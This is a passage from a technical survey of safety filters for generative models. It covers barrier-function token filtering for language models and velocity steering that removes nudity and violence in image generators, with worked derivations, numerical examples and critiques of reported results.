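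Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on GPT-3.5 with the barrier, which raised the success rate only slightly, from 43.0% to 43.5%. But the attack did not search for harmful messages that the barrier wrongly rates as safe, so the small increase is weak evidence of robustness.

### A barrier on the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, apply a barrier to the text itself. Their method, CBF-LLM, uses an evaluator b that gives a text x a positive value if it is acceptable and a negative one if it is not. Before the model picks its next token t, the filter adds each likely candidate to the text and allows it only if

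b(x + t) ≥ γ b(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

This is the step-by-step barrier condition from the latent-space robot planner, with γ in place of 1 − α. At γ = 0, the filter blocks only tokens that make the text unacceptable, and at γ = 1 it blocks any token that lowers the value.

The filter sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Suppose the current text has a value of 0.5 and there are four candidates:

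| Candidate | Value of b with it | Original probability | γ = 0 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that rescaling is the smallest possible change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P be the original distribution, Z the total probability of the allowed tokens, and P_A the rescaled distribution. For any distribution Q that uses only allowed tokens,

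KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_A) − ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_A. So the filter is a kind of projection that acts on probabilities instead of activations. The size of the edit is −ln Z, which in the example is 0.22 at γ = 0 and 1.61 at γ = 1.

### Tests on positive text

CBF-LLM tests text for sentiment but not for harm. The evaluator is a small classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be positive, neutral or negative, and b is the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. The classifier was trained on complete texts, so it may misclassify the unfinished ones that the filter passes to it.

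Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on 50 five-token openings from Reddit. The evaluator rated the openings as positive, but not Llama 3 8B's continuations of them. The filter kept b positive, by design. The change was smaller in a language-model judge's scores, where average positivity rose from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39 for γ from 0 to 0.8. Naturalness fell from 0.38 to between 0.33 and 0.36. There was no clear trend across these values of γ, so the test does not show that limiting how fast b can fall works better than only blocking unacceptable text.

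At γ = 1, every token had to make the text more positive, which left few natural ways to continue. Positivity rose to 0.66, but the filter rejected about 10,500 candidate tokens per text, compared with 300 to 575 at the other settings, and each token took almost five times as long to generate as without a filter. One continuation ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter".

Checking every token can also block a sentence that starts badly and ends well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" A second version therefore samples three tokens at a time and checks only the result. The evaluator classified all of its texts as positive. A rival method that picks the best of several samples without a constraint failed on 30% of texts when choosing from two samples, but on none when choosing from five.

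### Blocking and correcting

Both filters work like shields, because they block unsafe steps without editing the model's activations. Every activation is therefore the model's normal response to actual text, whereas a corrected activation may match no text at all, and later layers still have to produce a coherent continuation from it. Blocking tokens doesn't entirely remove this difficulty, because a filter can force the model into text it would almost never write, as the hashtags show.

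Blocking does worst on false alarms, as the dialogue barrier's effect on exam scores shows. SaP likewise lowered exam scores far more when it refused than when it corrected.

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, develop a theory of correction inside the model. They treat the model's layers as moments in time and let a controller steer only the first token's vector, to keep the toxicity score of the last token's state below a limit. The first token affects the last only through attention, so a controller that sets the first token's velocity can change the last token's acceleration but not directly its velocity. The barrier condition must therefore involve a second derivative, as it does for a robot whose commands set its acceleration. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state and for almost all attention weights, the first token can influence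 the last in every direction, but they leave the design of the controller open. All other vectors still come from the model's own layers, which might help keep the text coherent.

### When the evaluator or the model is wrong

An ordinary barrier lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a tiny error in the evaluator is enough to make an unsafe state look safe. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extend the theory of Silvestre and colleagues to keep b above a margin ε. One version of their method uses the function

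V(b) = ln(b/(b − ε)),

which grows without limit as b falls toward ε. The filter makes V decrease whenever b is below a chosen target, so b recovers before it reaches the margin. With ε = 0.1, for example, V is 0.1 at b = 1 and 2.4 at b = 0.11.

If the evaluator is never wrong by more than δ, and δ is smaller than the margin ε, the true value stays at or above ε − δ. For example, with a margin of 0.1 and an error of at most 0.05, the true value is at least 0.05. But the error bound must hold for every state the model can reach, including edited ones, and an attacker will look for the inputs on which the evaluator is most wrong. Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a small simulated transformer and state that their guarantees concern an idealised model and its score, not deployed language models.

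CBF-LLM avoids one of these problems because it needs no theory of how the language model behaves. It evaluates each candidate text directly, so b stays at or above zero whatever the model predicts, provided the text starts there and some candidate passes. If the evaluator is wrong, b still stays at or above zero, but the text may not be acceptable. Adding a margin larger than the evaluator's greatest error would also solve this, but the size of that error is unknown.

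The dialogue barrier depends on more assumptions. Its state has to capture the context, its predictor has to estimate the judge's score correctly, and the judge has to be right. The predictor also learned from GPT-3.5's answers, so with another model it may block messages that the model would have handled safely, or pass messages that GPT-3.5 would have answered harmlessly but a more capable model would not. If any of these assumptions fails, the theorem doesn't apply to the real conversation. The filter still blocks every message it flags, but the messages it lets through may be unsafe.

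## Combining attraction and repulsion in image generation

Image generators also build their output step by step, so a developer can correct them along the way. *Steering Fields* (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single formula that pulls toward a wanted concept and pushes away from an unwanted one. The triplet loss combines the same two forces, but only during training. The *Steering Fields* formula is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows when each force is stable.

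### From noise to an image

Text-to-image models such as FLUX1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. They work on a latent state z, a compressed image that a decoder converts to pixels at the end. In training, developers mix the latent x of a real image with noise ε,

z = (1 − t)x + tε,

and teach a network to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. The network sees only the mixture z, the time t and a caption. To generate an image, the model begins with pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly steps against the predicted velocity v until t reaches 0:

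z_next = z − Δt · v(z, t, prompt)

Researchers call these flow models. Steering Fields edits the velocity v, whereas the language-model methods edit activations inside the network. Each edit to v changes only the direction of the next step, and the model then computes a new velocity from where that step ends.

At each step, the method computes three velocities from the same state z: v_src for the user's prompt, v_tar for a target concept such as clothed people, and v_away for a concept to avoid, such as nudity. The network therefore runs three times per step instead of once. For nudity, Facchiano and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 50 prompts per concept, written in matched pairs that differ mainly in what people are wearing.

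### Solving for the steered velocity

The steered velocity is the one that minimises

L(v) = ‖v − v_src‖² + m‖v − v_tar‖² − l‖v − v_away‖²,

where m and l are zero or more. The first term keeps the velocity close to the user's request, the second penalises distance from the target, and the third rewards distance from the unwanted concept. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

2(v − v_src) + 2m(v − v_tar) − 2l(v − v_away) = 0

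Collecting the terms in v gives

v* = (v_src + m v_tar − l v_away)/(1 + m − l).

v* minimizes L only if 1 + m − l is positive. Expanding the squares in L gives only one term that is quadratic in v, (1 + m − l)‖v‖². If its coefficient is positive, L is shaped like a bowl with v* at the bottom. If the coefficient is negative, L is a dome with v* at the top, so the formula gives the worst possible velocity. If the coefficient is zero, L is normally a tilted plane with no lowest point.

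Written as a change to the user's velocity, the solution is

v* = v_src + a(v_tar − v_src) − b(v_away − v_src),

with a = m/(1 + m − l) and b = l/(1 + m − l).

### Bounded attraction, unbounded repulsion

With attraction alone (l = 0), the velocity moves m/(1 + m) of the way to the target. This fraction is always below 1, so the edit never overshoots. With repulsion alone (m = 0), the velocity moves away from the unwanted velocity by l/(1 − l) times their current separation.

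| Weight | Attraction alone: fraction of the way to the target | Repulsion alone: multiple of the separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 99 |
| 9 | 0.90 | no minimum |

Attraction is stable but weak, since moving an activation 90% of the way to its target takes a weight of 9. Facchiano and colleagues use attraction alone to blend concepts, producing images such as a dog merged with a plate of spaghetti. Such partial replacement would be less suitable for a safety filter because it could leave some unsafe content in the image.

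Adding attraction makes strong repulsion much milder. With l = 0.9 and m = 1, the denominator is 1.1, so a is about 0.91 and b is about 0.82, whereas b would be 9 with the same repulsion alone. But attraction only moves the point of instability from l = 1 to l = 1 + m. If m stays at 1 and l rises to 1.9, the denominator is 0.1, so a is 10 and b is 19. Even the attractive part then overshoots badly.

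The paper describes a and b as acting "independently and additively", which isn't quite right because they share a denominator. With m fixed at 0.3, raising l from 0.3 to 0.9 increases b from 0.3 to 2.25 and also increases a from 0.3 to 0.75.

In practice, Facchiano and colleagues stayed well away from the unstable region. After a search that involved more than 80,000 images, they chose m = l = 0.3 for FLUX1 and m = l = 0.4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Equal weights make the denominator exactly 1, so on FLUX1 the edit is

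v* = v_src + 0.3(v_tar − v_away).

This has the same form as adding a steering vector to an activation, except that the model recomputes the vector at every step. It is stable at any strength but has no stopping point.

### Removing nudity and violence

The main safety test used two fixed sets of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity, Ring-a-Bell (79 prompts) and P4D (151 prompts), with 64 random seeds. Of the four rival methods, UCE, ESD and EraseAnything remove a concept by changing the model's weights, while SAFREE edits the prompt's embedding.

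The table gives the percentage of images in which an automatic detector found nudity. The last column is the FID, a distance between the statistics of two sets of images. Here it compares each method's images for 1,000 ordinary captions with those of the unsteered model, so zero means no change.

| Model and method | Ring-a-Bell | P4D | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX1, unsteered | 70.7 | 55.7 | 0 |
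| UCE | 72.3 | 56.1 | 38.3 |
| ESD | 41.9 | 31.0 | 47.6 |
| EraseAnything | 63.0 | 38.9 | 28.5 |
| Steering Fields | 37.3 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unsteered | 47.3 | 44.3 | 0 |
| SAFREE | 36.1 | 33.3 | 46.0 |
| Steering Fields | 29.0 | 23.4 | 46.4 |

Steering Fields had the lowest nudity detection rate in every comparison, though more than a third of FLUX1's Ring-a-Bell images still contained nudity. On ordinary captions, the images matched the text as well as before, but the FID shows that they changed about as much as with the rival methods. The formula predicts this change, because with equal weights the edit still applies when the user's request is harmless.

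The results for violence on FLUX1 were less favourable. Facchiano and colleagues used one short list of words for each concept ("happy, peaceful, calm" for the target), which worked better than averaging 50 prompts. The violence score fell from 0.80 to 0.55 on one set of prompts and from 0.65 to 0.34 on another, slightly lower than EraseAnything's 0.61 and 0.37. But the caption-matching score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.28, and the FID was 48.8, the highest of the four methods tested.

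Steering Fields also did better on both nudity removal and FID than a fixed steering vector built from the same 50 pairs of prompts and added to FLUX1's activations. The best fixed vector reduced nudity on Ring-a-Bell to 41.8%, with an FID of 40.6. However, it used the highest strength tested, and the detection rate was still falling steeply (57%, 48% and 42% at strengths of 5, 6 and 7). A stronger vector might have removed as much nudity as Steering Fields, but it would probably have changed ordinary pictures even more. The comparison also can't separate the effect of recomputing the direction at every step from the effect of applying it to the velocity instead of an activation, because Steering Fields does both.

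The paper reports no safety test with attraction alone or repulsion alone, so it doesn't show how much each contributes or whether the combination beats a well-tuned version of either. It also doesn't include an adaptive attack. Facchiano and colleagues acknowledge that the method only partly suppresses nudity when a prompt describes intimacy without mentioning nudity, and that someone has to tune the weights by hand for each use.

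### Repulsion in the wrong places

The formula has another weakness, which the table illustrates on a number line. The unwanted velocity is at 0, the target is at 1, and the table shows where three source velocities end up.

| Source velocity | Attraction alone, m = 1 | Repulsion alone, l = 0.5 | Both, m = 1 and l = 0.9 | Both, m = l = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, same as unwanted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.3 |
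| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.8 |
| 1, same as target | 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.3 |

Repulsion alone does nothing when the source equals the unwanted velocity, because there is no direction to push it in. It also pushes hardest on sources already farthest from that velocity. Adding attraction fixes the first problem but not the second, and any source already at the target moves past it.

Many image generators accept negative prompts, which list things the user doesn't want in a picture. They usually implement these by reversing the sign of the guidance that pulls an image toward a prompt. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) point out that a pull should get stronger with distance, while a push should be strongest close to the unwanted concept. A reversed pull instead pushes harder as the image gets farther from that concept. To correct this, they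 multiply the push by p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the unfinished image belongs to the unwanted class. The factor is 9 when p is 0.9 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

*ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage on 100 pairs of similar-looking image classes by asking a model for one class while steering it away from the other. With an ordinary negative prompt, 99.96% of images avoided the unwanted class, but only 49.6% showed the requested one. With a push that fades to zero as the two predictions move apart, 99.3% avoided the unwanted class and 91.0% showed the requested one. A test that counted only unwanted images would have slightly favoured the ordinary negative prompt.

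A denominator that can reach zero is not always a defect. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, derive a velocity formula much like that of Steering Fields, but with weights that depend on the current state. Let r be the probability density of that state among unwanted images divided by its density among wanted ones. With v₊ and v₋ as the wanted and unwanted velocities and α as the strength, the formula is

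v = v₊ + k(v₊ − v₋), with k = αr/(1 + α − αr).

For α = 1, k is 0.05 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 1, and 19 at r = 1.9. The push becomes infinite only at r = 2, the edge of the region where the unwanted images dominate. Under the paper's assumptions, almost every path starting from noise stays on the safe side of this edge, so the zero in the denominator acts as a barrier. Real generators take finite steps, so Liao and colleagues keep the denominator from getting too small and can also cap k. On a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 fine-tuned toward safe images, their method reduced attack success on Ring-a-Bell from 15.2% to 6.3%.

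A method can also stop repelling partway through generation. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) repels the image from 515 stored unsafe pictures with a force that fades with distance. The paper uses a barrier-function argument to show that a fixed total amount of repulsion protects more when applied early, provided that it points away from the unsafe region near the boundary. In the experiments, attacks succeeded least often when repulsion covered only the first 20% or 40% of generation. Adding the method to SAFREE on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut attack success on Ring-a-Bell from 27.8% to 5.1% with little effect on image quality.

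Pushing early in generation is harder in newer models that produce an image in only a few steps. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, warn that the larger push needed at each step can make the image unrealistic. Their method makes almost no correction when a safety classifier is confident that the predicted final image is safe.

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) instead uses a safe set. Its method keeps the state inside a tube that narrows toward this set as generation proceeds, making the smallest correction needed at each step. This is attraction in the same sense as for activations, but it requires a mathematical description of which images are acceptable.

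### Which parts apply to activations

The derivation does not require v to be a velocity. If we replace v_src with a language model's activation h, v_tar with a safe activation, and v_away with a harmful one, the algebra gives the same solution and the same condition, 1 + m − l > 0.

Attraction never overshoots the target as long as the penalties for distance from the source and from the target both keep growing with distance, whether or not the distances are squared. Any point beyond the target is farther from the source than the target is, and it is also some distance from the target, so both penalties are higher there and it can't be the minimum.

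Unbounded repulsion, on the other hand, does depend on the squared form. Let D be the current distance from the unwanted state and d the distance after the edit, and keep the squared penalty for leaving the source. Three repulsion terms then give these steps away from the unwanted state:

| Repulsion term | Length of the step |
|---|---|
| −l d² | lD/(1 − l), if l is below 1 |
| −l d | l/2 |
| l max(0, R − d)² | l(R − D)/(1 + l) if D is below R, otherwise 0 |

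The second step is finite for every l and does not grow with D. The third step repels only within a radius R and covers l/(1 + l) of the remaining distance to that radius, the same fraction that attraction covers of the distance to its target. *Shielded Diffusion* (2024) uses this kind of limit to keep generated images from copying protected ones. It corrects the generation path only when the predicted image comes within a set radius of a protected image.

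Other parts of Steering Fields are harder to transfer to language models. A flow model can compute the velocity for a different prompt at the same state, so its target always fits the image in progress. A language model that reads a different prompt produces activations for a different text, which is why most steering methods rely on averages or learned boundaries. Errors in image generation also have a smaller immediate effect. With 20 equal steps, an error in one velocity moves the image by a twentieth of that error, and the next velocity can partly correct it. An edited activation passes into the next layer at full size, so a weight of 0.3 that works for images can't be used to choose a suitable strength for text.
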